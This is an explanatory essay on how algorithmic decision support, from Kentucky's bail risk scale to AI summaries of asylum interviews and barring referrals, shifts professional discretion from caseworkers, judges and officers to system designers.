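# Algorithmic decision support and the erosion of professional discretion

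## What is professional discretion, and how does a decision-support tool enter a case?

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a professional a prediction, a recommendation or a summary of a case while formally leaving the final decision to that person. Judges encounter it when they set bail, doctors when they read a scan, child protection workers when they receive a report about a child, and welfare caseworkers when they open a claim. The tools range from checklists that a clerk could add up by hand to large statistical models, and some now write summaries of the file. Agencies introduce them to inform professional judgment, and the common worry is that they erode it. Whether they do depends partly on what the professional was doing before the tool was introduced.

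Discretion is the freedom that rules leave a professional to decide a case on its particulars. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, notes that researchers often quote the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote in 1969 that an official has discretion wherever the limits on official power leave the official free to choose among courses of action, including doing nothing. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which can be wide or narrow. The ring is the standards set by an authority. Wallander and Molander (2014), who retell the comparison in *Disentangling Professional Discretion*, add that reasoning without any standards would be "free fantasy" and no longer discretion.

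### Why rules leave room

A rule has an "if" part and a "then" part, and either can be vague. Wallander and Molander locate discretion in that vagueness. Kentucky's bail law is vague in both parts. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court must consider whether an arrested person is a flight risk, but the section doesn't define the term. If the person poses a moderate risk, the court must "consider" satellite tracking, drug testing or closer supervision, but the section doesn't specify which to choose.

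Legislatures that try to close such gaps seldom make much progress. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) gave two reasons. Some work is too complicated to reduce to a program. Nobody can write instructions, for example, for every hostile encounter a police officer may walk into. People also want a court to respond to the circumstances of the particular offense, even though uniform sentences might be more equal.

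The evidence in a case is also rarely complete. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe the Dutch officials who once awarded student grants by hand. The size of a grant depended on the parents' income, which the official had to estimate when the parents were small shopkeepers without adequate accounts. A more detailed rule would not have supplied the missing figure. Møller, writing for the Danish research project Magtudredningen 2.0, adds that frontline professionals often have to act first and reflect afterwards, and that even then they can seldom be sure they chose rightly.

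Heavy caseloads also create discretion. Police officers see more offenses in a day than they could ever make arrests for, so they choose which ones to act on. Welfare departments have encyclopedic regulations that change constantly, and Lipsky observed that staff could be expected to follow only the most basic of them. Adding rules may therefore leave discretion as wide as before, because staff still have to choose which rules to apply.

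### Lipsky's street-level bureaucrat

Lipsky called the people who make these choices "street-level bureaucrats", meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions. They include teachers, police officers, social workers, health workers and judges. His central claim was that they make policy. A statute may promise a benefit, but what citizens receive is the sum of thousands of small decisions by these workers and the routines and shortcuts they invent to manage their work.

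One of Lipsky's examples concerns doctors in the US government's hospitals for veterans. The rules barred them from treating outpatients who were not awaiting admission. Doctors put many people on the pre-admission list, but few of those people ever entered the hospital. When the government later allowed outpatient care, one hospital's new outpatient program took in 148 patients in five months, while its pre-admission list shrank from 122 to 73. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had been using the exception to give the treatment they thought right.

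Unlike that story, another of his shows discretion in a bad light. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule meant to integrate its projects racially, under which applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to protect their traditional clientele, elderly white tenants, coached favored applicants on how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing. Some managers did not report vacancies, or showed unwelcome applicants only the worst apartments.

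Lipsky also found little unhurried, individual judgment in these offices. Street-level bureaucrats train to respond to individuals but, with too many clients and too little time, process them by category. Any comparison with software has to account for this, because a tool that sorts people into bands enters an office where tired officials already do so, less openly. Lipsky nonetheless thought society unwilling to "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats." By 2002, Bovens and Zouridis were describing agencies that had partly done so, first by putting officials behind screens and then by letting software decide routine cases.

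### Authority, use and skill

The phrase "erosion of discretion" conflates three losses. Hupe distinguishes the discretion that a rule-maker grants from how people use it. Wallander and Molander distinguish the opportunity to judge from the capacity to judge well. Together, these distinctions give three things that can each erode without the others: authority (what a professional may decide), use (whether the professional ever departs from the tool) and skill (whether the professional could decide well without it).

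Judges in New York lost some of their sentencing authority without any software being involved. Under Governor Nelson Rockefeller, the state set severe mandatory sentences for drug dealers. A person on methadone who occasionally sold a dose faced a minimum of life imprisonment, and judges could no longer give less. But court officials could still tell such a person from a trafficker, and they acted on the difference where they could. According to Lipsky, District Attorney Richard Kuh began charging these defendants with other crimes, chosen because the penalties fitted what they had done.

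Caseworkers can stop using their discretion even if the law doesn't change. A caseworker may have full power to reject the decisions a system proposes and be able to see which ones are wrong, but still sign them all because there are ninety more in the queue. Lipsky had already described "rubberstamping" as one of the coping habits in overloaded offices.

A loss of skill is the hardest loss to see. Suppose a doctor has read scans with a tool for ten years. She is allowed to overrule it and does so several times a week, but her corrections have become no better than guesses. Anyone who counted her overrides would conclude that her judgment was sound, and the right to overrule would not help her much. In *Professional Discretion and Accountability in the Welfare State*, Molander, Grimen and Eriksen (2012) draw a related distinction between measures that constrain the space for discretion and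 measures that improve the reasoning inside it.

### One case, from record to decision

Kentucky's bail system is a good example of a decision-support tool in use because the arithmetic is simple and public. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used one fixed version of its Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a list of twelve yes-or-no questions. Albright (2025) recounts in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the state's pretrial agency had built the tool by fitting a statistical model to its own court records. The tool predicted whether a released defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial.

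The table shows the points Albright lists for each answer that counts against a defendant, along with a hypothetical defendant's score. Police have arrested him on a new misdemeanor charge while an earlier case is pending. He has missed a court date and has misdemeanor convictions and a history of drug abuse. He also has a settled address and a part-time job, both verified.

| What counts against the defendant | Points | Invented defendant |
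|---|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 | 0 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier missed date in a criminal traffic case | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanor convictions | 2 | 2 |
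| Earlier felony convictions | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **13** |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The man's score of 13 is at the top of the moderate band. If the pretrial officer cannot confirm his job, perhaps because the employer does not answer the phone, his score rises to 14 and he is classified as high risk.

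From June 2011 that point also changed the advice. A new state law recommended release without money bail, meaning the defendant pays nothing to go home, for low and moderate scores and made no recommendation for high ones. A defendant with 13 points came with a recommendation of no money bail, and a defendant with 14 came with no recommendation (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). The extra point therefore removes the advice to release the man but does not produce advice to jail him.

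Within 24 hours of booking, the pretrial officer telephoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged incident, and gave the risk level but not the points. The judge therefore could not know whether a "moderate" defendant had scored 6 or 13, or that a "high" one had missed "moderate" by one unverified job. But the judge also heard details that the score left out. In all eight sample calls that Albright listened to in 2019, the officer read from the police report's account of the incident. Such details are private information in the sense used here, meaning information about a case that the professional has and the tool lacks.

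The judge then decided, usually in a few minutes and without seeing the defendant. A judge who departed from the recommendation, which is called an override, had to give a reason, but "flight risk" was enough. Under the statute, the court "shall" release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, which reads almost like a command, but Albright describes a recommendation that a judge could set aside in a couple of words.

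### Prediction, recommendation and rule

The score and the advice are different kinds of statement. A score is a factual estimate: people with more points should miss court or face arrest more often than people with fewer. It can be wrong, and court records can show that it is wrong. (Somebody did choose which outcomes to count, and treating a missed hearing and a new arrest as one kind of failure is itself debatable. Given that choice, though, the estimate is open to test.)

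A recommendation attaches an action to the score, and the right cut-off for that action cannot be derived from case records. Kentucky set its cut-off between 13 and 14, which meant recommending release without money bail in 90 percent of cases. Before the law, judges had granted such release in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature set it ten points higher because it wanted fewer people in jail. A legislature with other priorities could have kept the same twelve questions and points but set the cut-off at 4, and there would have been no statistical grounds for objecting.

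The line determines how many people who would have returned to court the state will jail in order to hold some who would not. Jailing someone who would have returned and releasing someone who would not both do harm. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

In July 2013, Kentucky replaced its scale with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many American counties share. The tool produces only scores, and a local team writes a separate grid that turns them into advice. Advancing Pretrial's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* calls for the grid to fit local statutes, policies and resources. In Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a defendant with the worst score on both scales has an estimated 65 percent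 chance of appearing in court and a 47 percent chance of avoiding arrest, and the grid still assigns a level of release. The City of New Orleans sorts its scores into five risk levels and moves a defendant up one level for a violence flag. Advancing Pretrial's *Promoting Success* holds that such a grid should never include detention, a position about liberty that could not be derived from the data.

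Albright arranges the possible roles of a tool along a range with four positions:

- With no tool, the professional estimates the risk and also decides how much risk is too much.
- With a prediction only, the tool supplies an estimate and the professional still draws the line. Kentucky worked this way before June 2011, when officers could mention the risk level or leave it out.
- With a prediction and a recommendation, someone else has drawn the line, and the professional may cross it.
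- With a binding rule, the score settles the outcome.

Kentucky has since moved some cases close to the far end of the range. According to the law firm Adams Attorneys, a later program makes most people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors who score between 2 and 7 on the newer tool eligible for automatic release before they appear in court. Judges no longer have authority over the first decision for those defendants. In the middle of the range, judges keep their authority, at least formally, but they may use their discretion less and lose skill in exercising it. The step from prediction to recommendation is easy to overlook there because the software may stay the same, but Albright found that it changed what Kentucky's judges did.

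### Four kinds of decision

The same tool would also face different conditions in each profession. A bail judge decides alone and in minutes. In Kentucky, if the defendant has not paid bail within 24 hours, the pretrial officer informs the court and the judge can reconsider. But as McKay points out, only mistaken releases come to light, when a defendant fails to appear, because nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have appeared.

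Doctors may have seconds or weeks to decide, and they often work in a team. What happens to the patient later shows whether the diagnosis was right, though not always soon or clearly, and colleagues or a court may review a decision that ended badly.

A welfare caseworker has to process applications fast enough to keep up with the caseload, and faces closer formal review than the others. In the Dutch system that Bovens and Zouridis describe, a superior often had to countersign decisions. Claimants could file an objection with the agency and then appeal to an administrative court without needing a lawyer.

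In child protection, the early decision is whether to screen a report in for investigation or screen it out and close it. A call screener usually makes that choice with a supervisor within hours or days, based on a phone call and the agency's records. A judge reviews the case if the agency later tries to remove the child, but a closed report may get no further review unless somebody calls again.

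## How did decisions move from the caseworker to the system designer?

The Dutch officials who awarded student grants lost their discretion over about twenty years, without any single decision to remove it. Bovens and Zouridis, who traced the change, noted that politicians approved the new rules and the spending on computers but never openly debated whether the result was desirable. Their account is based on the grants office and on the officials who once dealt with speeding drivers. Later writers on automation and discretion have extended or disputed it.

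### Student grants

The Ministry of Education long treated a student grant as more of a favor than a right. Its officials judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough. They knew most of the students, because much the same group applied each year, and sometimes phoned to ask how a student was doing. They gave women smaller grants than men, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw an applicant arrive by car, he decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

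Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first only stored information and printed the officials' decisions. But to print decisions from a template, the office had to define categories of decision, and these categories let it assess more cases by a standard method. Once the method was standard, the office knew exactly which facts it needed and could standardize the questions on its forms too. The growing number of applicants also pushed it to standardize. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they usually pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

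In 1986 the officials lost their authority as well. A new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. The processors typed in students' answers, and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person assessed the application only if the student filed a formal objection. From about 1996 the processors began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the agency took income figures directly from the tax authorities.

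### Speeding fines

Until 1990, a speeding driver in the Netherlands could encounter three officials with discretion. The police officer who stopped the car might give a warning or a ticket, depending on the impression the driver made. If the driver didn't pay, a public prosecutor looked at the circumstances and could propose a different sum or drop the case. If that didn't settle the case, a judge decided. Each of them could ask why the driver had been speeding and whether anyone had been in danger.

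The government then moved traffic offenses from criminal law to administrative law. This legal change mattered as much as the cameras, because criminal law had required an individual judgment and administrative law allowed a fixed fine. A camera photographed the license plate, police staff entered the data, and the computers of a new central collection agency, the CJIB, sent out the fine. The fine for driving 15 kilometers an hour over the limit was the same whatever the circumstances. Prosecutors could previously reduce the fine for a driver who proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not permit this. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, though few did.

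### Three types of agency

Bovens and Zouridis used these histories to distinguish three types of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases themselves. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases through software that proposes or structures most decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases, and staff design and maintain it.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
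|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computing | Supportive: records data | Leading: assesses cases | Decisive: runs the whole process |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal regime | Open rules, ample discretion | Detailed rules, little discretion | Detailed rules, no discretion in carrying them out |

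"None" applies to routine cases, since a specialist still steps in when a citizen complains or objects.

Decisions are more likely to move to system designers when the law has an if-then structure, which programmers can turn into a decision tree. A law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is much harder to program, and a bail statute that tells judges to consider an undefined "flight risk" is closer to this second kind. The shift is also more likely when the agency handles many similar cases and is centralized, since many independent offices would feel less pressure to build a common system. The agency also needs a coalition of lawyers and system designers, backed by managers who care about efficiency. These conditions reinforce one another, because once an agency has computers, the pressure to centralize and write more detailed rules increases.

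The theory covers only large "decision-making factories" that apply legal rules to thousands of cases. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way, and they set aside judges and health workers, whom Lipsky had counted as street-level bureaucrats. The theory therefore fits welfare offices much better than courtrooms or hospitals.

Bovens and Zouridis also saw benefits in the change. An official's prejudices could no longer affect a grant, nor could the sight of an applicant arriving by car. They cited a study of comparable agencies by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that decisions became legally much sounder when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggested in a footnote that the screen-level agency might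 be the worst of the three types. This result counts against the assumption that a person with a partial tool must do better than either alone, although one early study of Dutch agencies cannot settle the matter for other professions.

### The theory revisited in 2020

Eighteen years later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the theory in *Automated Discretion* (2020) with two newer Dutch cases. When parents register a birth, the municipality's data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares a child benefit application for them to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77 percent of these applications. Civil servants handled the rest, which involved either a possible fraud risk or a foreign element for which the database had too little information. At the tax administration, the computer decided about 90 percent of some 11 million annual returns.

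The main addition to the theory was that these agencies now formed chains. The tax administration's decision also fixes a citizen's official income, which other agencies use to award means-tested benefits. One agency can therefore treat another's mistake as an established fact. Some systems could not delete a decision that an agency had coded and later withdrawn, so staff could only attach a note that it was inaccurate. The software had grown in layers over many years, and even the IT experts could not isolate its decision rules.

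Zouridis and colleagues also found that discretion had spread to new kinds of staff. The CJIB housed a small group of developers away from its main operation and let them propose their own improvements. Managers had to approve the proposals, but in practice the developers determined much of what the agency built. Data analysts looked for patterns that could show which tax returns should be checked or which debts were worth pursuing. None of these people decided individual cases, but their work affected which cases reached a human. For example, tax officials still judged the returns of small and medium-sized businesses, but an algorithm selected the ones they saw.

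Ministers and senior managers remained formally in charge, but Zouridis and colleagues called for research on how much control these officials really had over their engineers. The researchers again made no claims about police, social work, schools or courts, although they thought some of the same trends were visible there.

### What designers decide

Before a statute can run on a computer, someone has to decide what its vague terms mean. The designers of the student grants system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation, according to Bovens and Zouridis. A designer's misreading affects every applicant the rule covers, rather than only one caseworker's files.

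Designers of predictive tools must also choose which outcome to predict. A child protection agency wants to know which children are in danger, but its records mostly show what callers and officials did. If designers train a tool to predict a child's removal from home, families resembling those whose children the agency removed before will score high. A tool trained to predict another call to the agency might rank the same families differently.

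Somebody then has to set the cut-off for action. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 referrals a year, and its tool sorts them into 20 equal bands of 50, with band 20 the riskiest. The agency makes investigation mandatory from band 18 upward, which covers three bands, or 150 families. If a manager lowers the cut-off to 16, it covers five bands, or 250 families. Caseworkers no longer decide whether to investigate the additional 100 families. The total number of investigations may rise by less than 100, since caseworkers would have chosen to investigate some of these families anyway.

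*The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, starts from the idea that design choices in such tools can function as policy decisions. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, extends the idea to software that makes no predictions. Examiners who decide disability claims for the US Social Security Administration must use a program called eCAT, which guides them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation of each decision. The agency once changed eCAT, without amending the regulation, so that examiners could not inadvertently base a decision on one particular rule. Talbert worries that a court reviewing such a case sees only the program's explanation and cannot tell that a line of reasoning is missing because the screens did not offer it. This change may simply have prevented mistakes,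 but the general point about the court record doesn't depend on the example.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes the result as a transfer of discretion from many frontline officials to a few designers and analysts. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out that a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, but an agency can soften a rule in its software only by redesigning the system.

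### How ICE changed a policy by changing its software

At US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), changing the design of a risk assessment tool had a large effect on decisions even though officers remained free to ignore it. ICE's parent department adopted the tool in 2012 for people in immigration custody. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), the tool was supposed to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or pose a danger. It could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor.

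On June 5, 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. The Department of Homeland Security said it wanted to align the process with a presidential order on immigration enforcement, according to a statement in the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

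Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made before and after that date. The people in custody are unlikely to have changed much overnight, so a sudden change in outcomes probably comes from the software. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers overrode the advice to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides.

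At the same time, ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk, which altered its predictions. Hausman could therefore measure only the combined effect of the changes, and could not show that removing the recommendation alone halved releases.

The officers' earlier deference to the tool was selective. When it still recommended release, they overrode that advice well over half the time, but they almost never overrode advice to detain. Designers therefore met a good deal of resistance if they wanted fewer detentions but very little if they wanted more. Hausman suggests that this pattern may reflect the officers' lack of independence, since they, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. Officers kept the authority to propose release throughout, but after June 2017 using it meant going against the software and, increasingly, their superiors.

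### Has discretion shrunk, grown or moved?

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, named two opposing views. According to the "curtailment thesis", technology reduces or abolishes frontline discretion. According to the "enablement thesis", it gives frontline workers and citizens additional resources for action.

The Dutch grants office supports curtailment about as clearly as a single case can, but the evidence is more mixed where officials still meet the people they judge. *Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) tested the thesis on 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors. It predicted that automation would make inspectors feel less free and therefore enforce the rules more rigidly. As expected, inspectors who worked with automated systems felt less free and enforced the rules more rigidly. They also paid more attention to the views of others,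 such as fellow inspectors, which the theory had not predicted. The loss of perceived freedom did not explain either change in behavior, so the study undermines curtailment as an explanation of how inspectors act, although it remains consistent with how they feel.

A similar dispute arose earlier in British social work, where some writers held that managers had ended social workers' discretion, partly through information technology. Evans and Harris replied in 2004, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, that both sides were treating discretion as something a worker either has or lacks, when it comes in degrees. They cited a study of three social work teams in one local authority that had no common approach to deciding who should get an assessment, despite central and local guidance. They also argued that more rules may create more discretion.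 This is plausible for a rule book, which somebody has to interpret in each case, but much less so for automated speeding fines, where the designers did the interpreting in advance.

The case that software supports professional discretion is strongest where it takes over routine searching. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, cite a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that flags possible irregularities in public contracts. Civil servants treat the alerts as starting points and may override them, but the example does not show how often they do. Goldsmith and Yang conclude that AI redistributes discretion across levels of government rather than simply restricting or enhancing it.

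In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) propose that automating a decision moves discretion, rather than removing it, to the people who can settle what the software cannot. They draw an analogy with the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly that tried to govern everything by rules. The rules could not specify when a machine would break down or exactly how to repair it, so the maintenance workers who could repair it gained a power over the factory that nobody had meant to give them. At the Dutch tax administration, for example, the people who gained discretion would include the officials who received the returns the computer had set aside.

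On this view, overrides should persist and follow a pattern, and *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) finds both in a homelessness service. Its mathematical model treats overrides as a limited budget that a caseworker must use over a fixed period. The best strategy is to depart from the official priority list only when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much budget and time remain. For a broad class of cases, the size of the benefits does not affect how often the ideal caseworker overrides the list. If every benefit doubled, the threshold would double too, and the caseworker would make exceptions just as often.

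In the service's records, overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. That looks like people using up a budget while they still had it, although a weekend backlog could also explain the Monday peak. Either way, discretion had persisted despite the official policy, but a homeless person's chance of benefiting from it varied with the day of the week and the time of year.

If discretion moves to designers, they exercise it before or after a case is decided, not during the decision. In *Street–Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) use the title phrase for software that makes decisions about people directly, as Lipsky's officials did. An official can refine a criterion while deciding a novel case, but an algorithm applies the criterion it already has. Its designers can correct that criterion only afterwards, if somebody notices the error.

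Their example is Facebook, which banned nudity and then, after mothers protested in 2008, made an exception for breastfeeding. Human moderators soon had to decide whether a photo counted if the baby was not feeding, or if the child was much older. They debated what the exception was for and settled on a rule. The nudity-detection software that Facebook later used removed several of these kinds of photo, in line with its training. More training data would help only so much, because the rarest cases may have no precedent. Sending doubtful cases to a human is not a complete answer either, because software can misjudge a novel case with high confidence.

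The argument applies well to fixed scores and decision trees, including those in Kentucky, at ICE and in the Dutch agencies, but less well to a language model that can work through a written policy and an unusual set of facts before answering. Pääkkönen and colleagues also object that the theory mainly concerns software acting alone. A caseworker who still reviews the result can notice that a case is unusual and refine the criterion on the spot, if the unusual fact appears on the screen.

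## How do forms and AI summaries change what a professional sees of a case?

After a home visit, a social worker must decide what to record and how to describe it. "The mother refused to answer" and "the mother did not answer" may describe the same moment, but a later reader could draw different conclusions from them. Choosing and describing the facts is part of professional discretion. A tool that takes over this work can therefore narrow a professional's judgment before any risk score appears, even if the professional keeps full authority over the decision.

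### Structured forms

Structured forms replace a written account with fixed fields, such as boxes to tick or behaviors to rate. Child welfare agencies adopted them to make assessments more consistent, since two caseworkers writing freely might record different things about similar families. But a form omits any fact that has no field. The caseworker may still remember it, but a supervisor or later caseworker who reads only the form won't learn of it, and any software that uses the answers will lack it too.

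Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, studied such a form in a two-year ethnography of a private non-profit agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. Saxena observed 80 meetings about cases and then interviewed 20 people. Most were supervisors or consultants with long experience, and only two were frontline case managers, a job most people there leave within two years.

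The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) form has 104 items. Its designers meant it to help a team record and share its view of a child's needs. Policymakers later used the answers to allocate resources. An algorithm now uses the ratings to recommend mental health services, set the level of foster home the child should live in, and calculate how much the state pays the foster parents. Caseworkers fill in the form within 30 days of a child's arrival or move, and then every six months. They rely on information from the foster parents, who have a financial interest in the result.

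CANS covers the child's behavior over the previous 30 days, which leaves out some of what the staff know. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. The form had no place for a need that staff could predict, so they edited the scores in advance. The form also left out the people or events that triggered a child's behavior. A clinical therapist added that children often behave worse when they start therapy because they are beginning to confront their trauma, so the form shows this progress as decline. The therapist had no objection to CANS as a structured way to talk about children, but said that staff often just entered the data, looked for improvement and decided on that basis.

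Once the ratings determined payments, people began to manipulate them. Good foster homes were scarce, and caseworkers exaggerated children's needs so that foster parents would receive enough money to keep them. Some foster parents also pressed for higher ratings. One supervisor described parents who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next. Foster parents who worked hard to help a child could lose money, because the payment fell when the child improved. Staff also changed ratings when the algorithm recommended a residential center that had no openings.

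Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra labor caseworkers do to make a system function for their clients. Caseworkers had to assess the child and then work out which answers would produce an acceptable result. Experienced staff taught newcomers how to do this without arousing suspicion. Because of the false ratings, some children went to therapy they didn't need, and the agency's data no longer showed what children did need. A program director rejected the word "gaming" and said that staff were interpreting CANS as they would any other policy. Lipsky's hospital doctors had done much the same when they put outpatients on the pre-admission list. The agency's caseworkers still used discretion, but they used it while entering data, and their reasons went unrecorded. The ethnography explains why caseworkers altered ratings but can't show what share they altered.

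The agency's own tool, 7ei, suggests that structure alone was not the problem. In a meeting, staff discuss the case and score seven areas of the child's life, including relationships and the caregiver's capacity. Their notes stay linked to the scores. The tool tracks change over time and does not predict an outcome. A decline can lead to a consultation with a clinical supervisor. Staff preferred 7ei to CANS and believed it helped some families, although the study had no comparison group to test this. The tool required training and long meetings, which many overloaded agencies would struggle to provide.

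### Notes written by a language model

Anyone can read a blank form and see which questions are missing. Omissions are harder to spot in AI summaries because a language model may leave out something different in each case.

Social workers most commonly use AI for note-taking. A social worker records a visit on a phone, software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a case note or assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found 85 local authorities using such tools in social care, according to the British charity CARE (2026). Newcastle City Council requires staff to review the transcript and correct any errors or omissions before they paste the note into its records.

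The reported time savings are large. In a pilot described by the children's charity Coram (2025), staff completed case notes and assessments 50 to 60 percent faster, and writing up a supervision meeting took under 10 minutes instead of 40. Practitioners in a trial with 20 staff estimated that they saved around 11 hours a week, according to Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*. Both pilots were small.

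There is less evidence on errors. Coram reports transcript accuracy of over 96 percent, but a note based on an accurate transcript can still be misleading. If the figure is the share of words transcribed correctly, the transcript of a 5,000-word conversation could contain almost 200 mistakes. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse the meaning of what a child said.

In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). Almost all the social workers described meaningful benefits from AI transcription, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*, but the researchers also found that councils' evaluations focused on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. Interviews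 can show that such errors occur, but not how often they remain after a social worker's review.

Writing up a visit is slow partly because the writer is still working out what the visit meant. A social worker who corrects a finished AI draft may do less of that thinking, even if every sentence in the draft is true.

### Summaries of the file

A language model can also summarize documents that other people wrote. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a British agency, keeps lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers refer cases to it, and its caseworkers decide which ones to pursue. In October 2026, the DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarizes these referrals. Illingworth (2026) quotes the record and examines the tool's safeguards in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*.

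The tool extracts what it identifies as key information from the evidence and cites a document for each point. The summary is already attached when a caseworker first opens a referral made through the online portal. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or 75 each. The DBS says caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision, and it names undue reliance on the summaries as a risk. It tested the tool on fabricated data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real cases, but Illingworth found no published accuracy figure.

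The tool searches the documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes the summary from them. Automated checks test whether the summary follows from those passages but, as Illingworth points out, not whether the search found the right ones. Suppose a 60-page referral describes an incident on page 5 and an earlier complaint from another employer on page 41. If the search misses page 41, the summary can still describe the incident correctly, with a working citation, and pass the checks. The caseworker will then not see that the incident is part of a pattern unless she reads the whole file.

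The DBS sends anyone it intends to bar a letter with the evidence and allows eight weeks to respond, so they can correct a mistake. If a caseworker closes a case because the summary left something out, no such letter is sent, and there may be nobody to object. In its guidance *How to make a good quality barring referral*, the DBS itself asks employers for first-hand witness statements, "not summary".

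### What the asylum trials measured

The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has measured more than the DBS or the councils. It tested a tool that summarizes asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that decision-makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent. Sampled decisions were of similar quality in both groups.

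However, specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore didn't test what happens when a decision-maker receives a bad summary. The timings were also self-reported.

The Home Office gave the AI summary tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Specialists sampled 203 summaries over the next four months and failed 22 percent at the first review, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They also failed 30 of the 56 that went to a second review. The Open Rights Group, a campaign organization that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, estimates that the sample covered about 0.3 percent of cases.

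The 22 percent failure rate is not directly comparable with the pilot's 9 percent. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the marking rule, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for orientation or scores poorly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score there cannot make it fail. The failure rate may therefore understate omissions, which the pilot did count.

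Illingworth also argues that the summary saved the 23 minutes only to the extent that it replaced the transcript. That goes a little too far, because a person can read a long document faster after seeing an outline, and some users described the summary as a refresher. In a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the government said that decision-makers must read all the evidence, but the average saving can't show whether they read faster or skipped pages.

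Asylum seekers are the people most likely to notice a missing fact, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that it has used AI, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Illingworth notes that they may correct the interview record but can't see the summary.

### Why a summary is harder to resist than a score

A risk score gives a professional a conclusion to compare with her own. A Kentucky judge who hears "moderate risk" can disagree and override the recommendation, and researchers can count these overrides. A summary instead affects the evidence the professional uses to reach her conclusion. It may contain no recommendation to override, and a caseworker who never learns that a fact is missing can't know that the summary affected her decision.

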